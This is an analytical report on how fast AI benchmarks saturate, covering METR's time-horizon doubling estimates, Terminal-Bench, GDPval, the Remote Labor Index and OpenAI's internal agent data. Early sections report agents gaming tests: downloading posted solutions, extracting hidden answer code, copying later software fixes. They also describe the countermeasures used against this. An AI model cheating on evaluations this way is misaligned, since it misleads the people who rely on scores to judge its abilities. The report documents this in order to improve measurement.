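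Terminal-Bench allows internet access, which makes cheating harder to prevent. The best-documented case involves ForgeCode, an agent that starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several attempts, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The Terminal-Bench team changed the scores for those attempts to zero.

In other cases, the people who submitted the agent had altered the test. OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1. The team removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, had access to the hidden tests, which the company said was an accident. The team removed that entry too and invited QuantFlow to submit again.

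Since then, the team has required a full record of every successful attempt on version 2.0 and uses an AI model to check these records for cheating. Version 3.0 also runs the tests in a separate environment that the agent can't reach. The team tells agents not to look for solutions online, and reports that this works surprisingly well. For version 4.0, the team removed two tasks because their solutions had become public.

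Removing a task may be the safest response when many agents find the same shortcut in it. On Senior SWE-bench, a newer programming test, agents repeatedly copied fixes from later releases of the software they were supposed to repair. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* says the company dropped five tasks from the score for this reason.

Even a little undetected cheating can change the order of the leaders. Each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 is worth 1.1 points, and the top five entries are within 1.6 points of each other, so two copied solutions would move an agent from fifth place to first.

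## METR's time-horizon tasks: the suite that measures the doubling time

METR's time-horizon tasks are a fixed set, so models can saturate them like any other benchmark, and have already done so twice. The first suite measured the best models' horizons reasonably precisely for about nine months, and the second did so for between three weeks and just over three months, depending on the standard of precision. The doubling time has remained more reliable than the individual horizons, but it describes self-contained software tasks that a computer can mark, and models do less well on work that needs judgement.

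### From timed tasks to a trend line

The first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps in a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people 1 minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research.

People spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at these tasks. They often failed the harder ones, succeeding in only 286 of the 558 attempts that Kwa and colleagues collected on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The researchers had no usable human completion time for 21 tasks, so they estimated how long those would take a person.

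Some tasks produce a score, such as how much faster a program runs, which METR converted to success or failure by setting a threshold at human level. On RE-Bench, for example, an agent succeeds if it matches the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Each agent gets about eight attempts at each task. In the logistic fit, closely related tasks count for less, so a family of 16 similar tasks has the same total weight as four unrelated ones.

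The trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the models' time horizons against their release dates. From GPT-2's 2 seconds in early 2019 to o3's 110 minutes in spring 2025, the horizon doubled 11.7 times in about 74 months, or once every 6.3 months. The line fitted to all the leading models gives a slightly longer doubling time of 207 days, or 6.8 months, because o3 lies above it.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the margin of error by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random selection of task families, tasks and attempts from their data. The middle 95% of the resulting doubling times ran from 166 to 240 days.

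### Estimates by suite and period

| Suite | Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, original paper | 2019 to spring 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 |
| Version 1, with later models | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| Version 1 | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| Version 1 | Since 2024 | 109 days | – |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | – |
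| November 2026 update | Recent models | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | – |

The estimated doubling time depends most on the period chosen. On the first suite, the doubling time since 2024 is just over half the doubling time since 2019.

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to version 1.1 in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the tasks had changed. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them.

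Progress has probably sped up since 2019, because both suites give shorter doubling times for recent years. It is less clear that progress is still speeding up. The latest figure, about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2024. But the two figures come from different tasks, and short periods contain few record-setting models, so the difference could easily be noise.

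### Why the estimates get vague near the ceiling

A model's horizon is easiest to measure when the model fails about half of some group of tasks. Once it completes nearly all of them, one or two results can greatly change the estimate. For a hypothetical suite of 31 tasks of 16 hours each, and a success curve with the usual slope of 0.6, the fitted horizon depends on the number of tasks completed as follows.

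| Tasks completed | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 13 of 31 | 11 hours |
| 15 of 31 | 15 hours |
| 17 of 31 | 20 hours |
| 26 of 31 | 107 hours |
| 28 of 31 | 211 hours |
| 30 of 31 | 814 hours |
| 31 of 31 | No upper limit |

In the middle of the range, two more successes raise the horizon by about a third. At 28 successes, two more nearly quadruple it, while two fewer only halve it. The interval is therefore wider near the ceiling and extends further above the estimate than below it.

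METR's own results follow this pattern.

| Model | Suite | Horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Version 1 | 2.3 hours | 1.1–4.7 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Version 1 | 4.8 hours | 1.8–21 hours | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Version 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Version 1.1 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12.5 |

The shape of the curve also matters more near the ceiling, because less data constrains it. When METR fitted a range of reasonable curves to Claude Opus 4.6's results, the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. Other models' horizons generally varied less. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed early models' horizons less.

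### How long each suite lasted

METR prepared version 1.1 because the first suite was running short of hard tasks. It revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest.

The additional long tasks made the estimates more precise but didn't raise the suite's upper limit, because none took longer than about 30 hours. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 became about 40% narrower on a logarithmic scale. Most of that gain came from the number of long tasks, since more than doubling it should narrow the interval by about a third. METR said at the release that the new suite still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

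Three weeks later, METR published the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, called the suite nearly saturated. Of its 19 software tasks estimated to be longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by early March that seemed much too low.

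How long each suite stayed reliable depends on how much uncertainty one accepts. One possible standard is that a time horizon is usable if the upper end of its uncertainty interval is at most ten times the lower end. By that standard, the first suite lasted nine months, from its release on 19 March 2025 until METR added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December. Version 1.1 came out on 29 January 2026 and lasted 22 days, until METR added Claude Opus 4.6.

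METR itself sets a higher limit. On 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By that standard, version 1.1 of the suite lasted 99 days.

To reach METR's limit, the best horizon had to grow from 5.3 to 16 hours. At 89 days per doubling, those 1.6 doublings should take 141 days. METR posted the notice 140 days after it first added Claude Opus 4.5. The match is this close partly by luck, since these are the dates of measurements, not model releases. Version 1.1 came out 41 days into that period, so almost a third of the time had passed before anyone could use the new version, much as the life formula predicts when construction is slow.

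Both suites could probably still rank models after the estimates of the models' horizons had become imprecise. If the selected tasks happen to be easy, every model's estimated horizon rises, so much of the error is shared and matters less when comparing two models. For example, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overlap a good deal, but the two models may still have performed differently on the tasks they both attempted.

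After the notice in May, METR had no reliable time-horizon estimate for the best models for over six months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would have grown by a factor of 3.5 in that time. METR relied on other tests in the meantime. It had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release and used five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another used a set of rated arguments to test reasoning about concepts.

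Cheating made the horizons even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The difference is at least 4.6 doublings, or well over a year of progress at the current rate. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend, but counting it as failure may be too strict, since the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating.

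### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new suite whose tasks should take people far longer than those in earlier suites. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

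If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew by 1.7 doublings between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out about seven months later. That is about four months per doubling, which fits the reported rate, though the comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different suites.

In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in spring 2027. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the 40-hour figure could easily be far off.

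METR also added tasks without a clear right answer. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use. In another, the models rated philosophical arguments, and their ratings were worse than people's.

Press coverage of the evaluation-design task is confusing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Faisal's article gives the same two ratings, although its summary says that no model cleared the bar.

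Both reports can be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful. It might be competent, for example, but add nothing to the tests METR already has. Neither article defines the bar. The safest reading is that models improved noticeably within a year but still hadn't produced an evaluation METR wanted to use.

These results don't show how fast judgement is improving, because there are only a few such tasks and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into doublings. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on this kind of work will remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI evaluations, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the weak results.

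### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Critics of the trend often complain that METR has too few tasks in the range that matters, as shash42 did about the first suite. METR largely agrees and considers task selection the main source of uncertainty, since about 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. Its intervals account for this and often extend by a factor of two in both directions.

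Those intervals treat the human times as exact, but the times are quite noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times made the intervals 14% wider. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. People who would have needed a long time often fail, so averaging only the successful times makes a task look shorter than it is.

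Noise probably has the opposite effect on the longest tasks. If lengths are uncertain, the longest estimates will tend to be overestimates. One METR calculation suggests that correcting for this would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. Capping every task length at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

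A 30% error in a model's horizon has a much smaller effect on the doubling time. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon on version 1.1 grew from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, or 7.7 doublings. Reducing the last horizon by 30% leaves 7.2 doublings, which makes the estimated doubling time about 7% longer.

An error that differs between short and long tasks can do more damage. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. They suspected the time estimates, which assumed an engineer who already had a few hours' experience of the code and may have been especially low for easy tasks. If a 40-minute task is labelled 10 minutes and an eight-hour task is labelled correctly, going from one to the other looks like 5.6 doublings instead of 3.6, so progress seems over 50%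 faster than it was.

Timing more people would help, but it gets expensive as tasks get longer. Four attempts at each of 31 week-long tasks would take nearly 5,000 hours, about twice the time spent on all the human attempts for the first suite. Many of those attempts would probably fail. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from models' results, which is cheaper. This is attractive for new benchmarks, but it works only where tasks that take people longer are also reliably harder for models.

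### Does difficulty rise steadily with human time?

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a more flexible formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, β is the slope, and α is higher for more capable AI models. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, whereas in METR's version it would be a straight line. The only requirement is that f never falls, so a longer task can't be easier on average. All 26 AI models in the analysis share one f. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model, which predicted no better than the original method, probably because each curve had too little data.

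Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a version that uses item response theory, which estimates model ability and task difficulty on the same scale. This version lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family. To compare the methods, they divided the data into five parts, fitted each method to four of them and predicted the fifth. Their models predicted success better than METR's approach with a single shared slope.

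Apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, the fitted curve is close to a straight line. The flat stretch mainly affects the comparison between the first GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On version 1.1, their horizons are 3.5 and 60 minutes, a difference of 4.1 doublings. About three of those doublings fall within the flat stretch, so the gain in ability was probably much smaller than the horizons suggest.

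The flat stretch doesn't explain why the horizon has kept doubling so fast since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months apart, have horizons of 60 and 320 minutes, both above the flat stretch. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Two models are weak evidence for an exact rate, but the result is close to METR's latest figure. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself, and they found that how long a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty overall.

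The same problem could return with longer tasks. METR has few of them and knows their lengths less exactly, so it would be hard to notice another range where difficulty barely rises with length. If there is one around the length of a working week, models could get through it quickly, and their horizons would again rise faster than their abilities. Nguyen and Fithian therefore recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons.

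### Training on similar tasks

Models could also do well because developers train them on tasks like METR's. Direct contamination, or training on METR's tasks themselves, seems to be a fairly small problem. About 15% of the tasks in version 1.1 are public, including all five from RE-Bench, and METR asks developers not to train on them. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%.

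Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell 40%, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic says it didn't train the model on RE-Bench. Even if the scores are legitimate, the drop shows how much a leading model's horizon can depend on a handful of tasks.

Models can become specialised in the kind of task METR uses even if the tasks themselves are kept private. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that a computer can score all of METR's tasks, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A developer can generate thousands of programming problems with automatic tests, and training on these problems may improve a model's performance on METR's tasks even if it has never seen those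 tasks.

The skills gained this way are real and useful, so they don't invalidate the trend, but they make it risky to apply the same doubling time to work that can't be graded automatically.

### How realistic are the tasks?

Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the task set, which suggests that messiness lowers the time horizon without slowing its growth.

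This answers the objection fairly well, but even the messier half consists of self-contained, automatically scored tasks, so it can't show what happens when a model has to deal with colleagues or decide what is worth doing. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

How long a task takes also depends heavily on how well the person knows the project. In a small experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make changes to METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held more widely, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work for an experienced insider.

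A constant ratio of this kind would leave the doubling time unchanged. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the ratio is growing, based on OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's work. If so, METR's doubling time would be too short for ordinary work, and benchmarks built from such work should last longer.

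## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: tests built from paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two benchmarks built from ordinary paid work, came out in autumn 2025. By February 2026 the best models had reached 74% on GDPval but only 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Differences in task length explain only part of this gap. Neither benchmark was saturated by then, so it is too early to say how long such tests last before they saturate. OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work suggest that agents are improving at real tasks about as fast as on METR's software tasks, but from a much lower level. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, reads data from OpenAI as evidence of much slower progress.

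### GDPval: office work from 44 occupations

OpenAI released *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and OpenAI published 220 of them. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

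In one task, the model plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. Given a customer's request and a price spreadsheet, it has to find certain World Health Organization standards on the web and produce a quotation that meets them. In another, it has to turn two field investigators' reports on an insurance claim into a single PDF.

Experts then compare the model's work with a human professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. At least two experts graded each comparison in the original study. The most common headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

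### The Remote Labor Index: finished freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also made Humanity's Last Exam, released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, ten of which are public. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison for Epoch AI, reports that the freelancers came from Upwork and spent an average of 29 hours on each project. Clients paid about $600 per project, or roughly $21 an hour.

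Each project includes a version of the client's brief, any input files and the freelancer's finished work. For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. For another, a freelancer spent 30 hours arranging "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. These hours are self-reported and may be inaccurate, but they correlate well with what the clients paid.

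Raters judge whether a reasonable client would consider the model's version at least as good as the freelancer's. The original study used three raters. Raters look at the files in a web viewer, so the benchmark includes only work that people can judge by looking or listening. It therefore contains a lot of design, video and audio, and much less of the writing and research common in GDPval.

### Scores up to February 2026

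Brand and Burnham also included APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI, released it in January 2026.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Usual output | Office documents | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Written answers |
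| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them | Real projects | Experts wrote them to be hard for models |
| Grader | Experts compare with human work | Experts compare with human work | An AI model checks a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

When GDPval came out, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons. The best score rose to 74% in less than five months. Patwardhan and colleagues had described earlier progress on GDPval as roughly linear. Linear progress is compatible with a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight.

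Scores on the Remote Labor Index barely changed. The best agent at release, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. A score of 4% is about ten projects, and a difference of four projects could easily be chance.

The test conditions also improved. In the first evaluations, agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. In later evaluations, they had more software and much more time. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% with these changes, so the time limit wasn't the main obstacle.

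All these scores are from February 2026. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon on METR's tasks has grown about sevenfold since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do by the end of the year.

### Why the scores differ so much

Task length is not the main reason, because models did far better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents, where tasks take people only two hours. The table below applies the success curve from METR's tasks to all three benchmarks. The third column shows the score the curve predicts for a model with a 12-hour horizon, which is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column shows the horizon that would produce the actual score.

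| Benchmark | Average human time | Expected score | Actual best score | Horizon implied by that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 82% | 30% | 45 minutes |
| GDPval | 7 hours | 61% | 74% | 23 hours |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 32% | 4% | 44 minutes |

The comparison is rough because it treats all tasks in a benchmark as equally long and counts a win over an expert as a completed task. But the implied horizons differ by a factor of about 30, far too much for these simplifications to explain. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

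The low score on the Remote Labor Index is probably due in large part to file types, since models are generally worse at images, video and sound than at text. Agents also had to use awkward tools. One set-up was a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use less capable substitutes. Another steered agents towards Google's Veo 3 for making videos. Videos made that way have Veo's weaknesses, such as garbled text, however well the agent plans the project.

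APEX-Agents is hard partly because the model has to find the relevant files among duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients, whereas GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give it the information it needs and little else. In one APEX-Agents task, the model has to work out what shareholders would gain if a company became a real estate investment trust, using a file system that also contains files on unrelated companies. Mercor's reviewers also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how unrepresentative of real work this made them.

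The agents' tools may have lowered scores here too. The APEX-Agents harness offers 79 tools, many of which only repackage well-known Python libraries that models can already use directly. Brand and Burnham suspected that an ordinary coding agent such as Claude Code would do better.

The graders also affect the scores, though it is harder to say by how much. When graders check for a list of required facts, a polished answer can rarely make up for a missing fact. An expert who compares two reports may be more forgiving, or may judge partly by appearance, and little is known about how GDPval's graders made their decisions. A deformed earbud in an animation is also easier to notice than a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet, which could make grading stricter on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, even though the two use similar comparisons.

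None of the three tests includes the back-and-forth of a normal job, where a client changes the brief or a colleague answers a question. Brand and Burnham therefore expected high scores to mean that people would delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time checking the results, much as programmers already do, not that it could take over whole jobs.

### When does a win rate saturate?

A model that scores 50% against human experts is roughly level with them, and a better model can still score higher by winning more often.

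When ties count in the model's favour, a model that is only as good as the experts scores above 50%. If graders call a tie in 14% of comparisons, for example, the model and the expert each win 43%, so the model scores 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro also tied in 14% of its comparisons, but it won 60% and lost 26%, so it was clearly ahead of the experts by the graders' standards.

How ties are counted also affects how far apart two models seem. GPT-5.2, in its highest reasoning setting, won 50% and tied 21%. Its combined headline score of 71% is 3 points below GPT-5.2 Pro's, a gap too small to be statistically significant even with all 1,320 tasks. On wins alone, the gap is 10 points, which would be just significant with only the 220 public tasks.

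The achievable ceiling of a win rate is uncertain because some human work leaves little to improve. On a quarter of the tasks, for example, the expert's version might already be as good as it can be, as could happen with a simple price quotation. A perfect model would score 100% if graders called all of those comparisons ties. If graders instead picked winners at random, the model would lose half of those comparisons and score 87.5%. In that case, end point (a), 90% of the ceiling, would be about 79%, only 5 points above GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

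Long before that, the score becomes a poor way to compare models that are all better than the experts, because equal improvements add less and less to it. Under Arena's rating formula, for example, a model rated 150 points above the experts beats them 70% of the time, and three further gains of 100 points each raise this to 81%, 88% and 93%.

Graders may also fail to notice improvements. Suppose two models write sound legal memos, and one also correctly handles a rare exception that neither the human author nor the grader thought of. The grader may rate both memos as ties with the human version, giving the models the same score. The Remote Labor Index has a similar limit, since a video much better than the freelancer's counts the same as one that is just as good. On either benchmark, scores could bunch together while the models were still improving.

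Artificial Analysis partly avoids this problem with GDPval-AA, a version of the public tasks in which models compete against each other and Gemini 3 Pro picks the winner. The ratings have no fixed ceiling, but they don't show how any model compares with a human, and they depend on what the judge can notice. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA, which Brand and Burnham took as a sign that Opus 4.6 might score above 74% in OpenAI's grading.

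GDPval's difficulty can also change over time even if its tasks don't. More than half of the tasks involve research on the live web. By February 2026, two of the public tasks pointed to pages that were no longer accessible, and Brand and Burnham expected more to follow. About 5% of the tasks assume a date that has passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it were still in the future, but a model can now look up what happened.

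### Agents' Last Exam

A newer benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of work and does without human graders. Its 1,490 tasks from 55 fields were collected with more than 250 experts and are based on projects that had taken those experts days or weeks. Agents often have to combine professional desktop programs with code, for example to cut a running cheetah out of one video and place it convincingly in a race in another. Software then checks the result against the expert's version or a list of precise criteria. In the first results, from June 2026, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, passed fewer than half of the easiest tasks and under 10% of the hardest. The average across all agents on the hardest tasks was below 1%. The same combination of agent and model had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench.

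These pass rates could rise suddenly. According to *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control how long they run, agents receive partial credit from 0 to 1 on each task and fully pass only with a score of 1. An agent may therefore earn most of the credit on many tasks without passing them, and a small improvement could then turn those scores into passes. Partial scores would give earlier warning of saturation. Sun and colleagues published only about a tenth of the tasks and plan to replace public ones with private ones over time. This should limit contamination, but people will have to rerun older models to compare them with newer ones.

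### Does ability at ordinary work double every few months?

The economic benchmarks have too few scores to show a doubling time. OpenAI and Google have better data, because they can see how often agents succeed at tasks their own staff would otherwise do. These are AI research tasks, so they aren't typical of office work, but nobody designed them as tests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task in researchers' sessions with coding agents would take a person, and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several task lengths. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

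OpenAI gave newer figures in November in a second post, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The last two columns of the table below express the change in doublings, using the success curve from METR's tasks.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doublings | Months per doubling |
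|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Both rates are close to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated on METR's tasks. The corresponding 50% horizon rose from about 40 minutes in March to about two and a half hours in October. In METR's November results, recent models had a horizon of about a working week, roughly 16 times the October figure.

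The agreement on speed could partly result from which tasks researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in ability. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and the share of monitoring tasks rose from 20% to 40%, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September post did report a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring.

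People may also have become more ambitious in what they ask of agents, which would have the opposite effect. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This figure includes requests that the agent may not have completed successfully. If OpenAI's researchers likewise chose harder tasks within each time band, the success rates would understate how much the agents had improved.

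OpenAI's 25% figure counts only tasks that agents completed successfully without human intervention, so some of the other 75% may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) nevertheless reports the figure as agents failing three quarters of complex inference coding tasks.

Google's safety report on a model released in autumn, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is less optimistic. It concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research and development but hasn't significantly accelerated the process from end to end.

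### Naam's case for shorter horizons and slower growth

In September, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) questioned the idea of runaway AI progress. Two months later, Naam used the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work.

The comparison uses a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Naam puts this at about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. Converting the same models' general benchmark scores into METR-style horizons gives estimates 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

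Naam's post also shows a larger gap by comparing the two companies' figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's. But this compares the best models anywhere with the models a particular company's staff were using. The estimate also seems high, because at METR's usual ratio between the two horizons, a model with a 50% horizon of one working week would have an 80% horizon of about eight hours. The 33-fold gap is the fairer figure for OpenAI.

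Naam's post lists three objections that readers had raised. The first is that METR didn't measure the time horizons in the comparison directly. They were converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. Any error in the conversion changes the size of the gap, but is unlikely to remove a 33-fold gap, because METR's own results give a horizon of roughly eight hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

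If Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, that could explain part of the 133-fold gap, but not the 33-fold gap, which is a like-for-like comparison. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so it is hard to check whether its agents do much better in real work.

The most important objection is that some real requests are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in another team's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. If 13% of requests are like this, an agent has to complete 92% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's success curve, its 80% horizon would then be about a twelfth of its 50% horizon, instead of a fifth. That is almost exactly the ratio between the 12 minutes and the two and a half hours in OpenAI's data. A fairly small number of impossible requests can therefore make the 80% horizon very short, though the match doesn't prove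 that 13% of requests were impossible.

The two sets of human times may also not be comparable, because METR's are for newcomers to a project and OpenAI's may be for its own experienced researchers. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Multiplying OpenAI's 12 minutes by that ratio gives 1 to 3.6 hours, which would shrink the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

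These points weaken Naam's argument about the level of ability more than the argument about growth. A constant share of impossible requests wouldn't change the doubling time, and neither would a constant gap between insiders and newcomers. If the 80% horizon really has grown slowly, this may be because agents have become able to do longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. But June to October is only four months, and the success rates from March to October point to a doubling time of about four months. So the evidence that horizons are much shorter in real work is fairly good, but the evidence that they are growing more slowly is weak so far.

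Commenting on similar data from Anthropic, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects that AI will be able to do any task people understand well enough to specify, and that people will keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. On this view, models could saturate every benchmark made of well-specified tasks while people still did much of the work in the occupations those benchmarks cover.

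### How long economic benchmarks might last

The scores up to February 2026 give only minimum useful lives, about five months for GDPval and three and a half for the Remote Labor Index. The table gives a very rough estimate of the remaining useful life by extending the February scores along the success curve to 90%, assuming a ceiling of 100% and no change in the test conditions.

| Benchmark | Doublings still needed | Months from release to 90%, at 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
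|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1.9 | 12 | 18 |
| APEX-Agents | 5.1 | 19 | 36 |
| Remote Labor Index | 9.0 | 36 | 66 |

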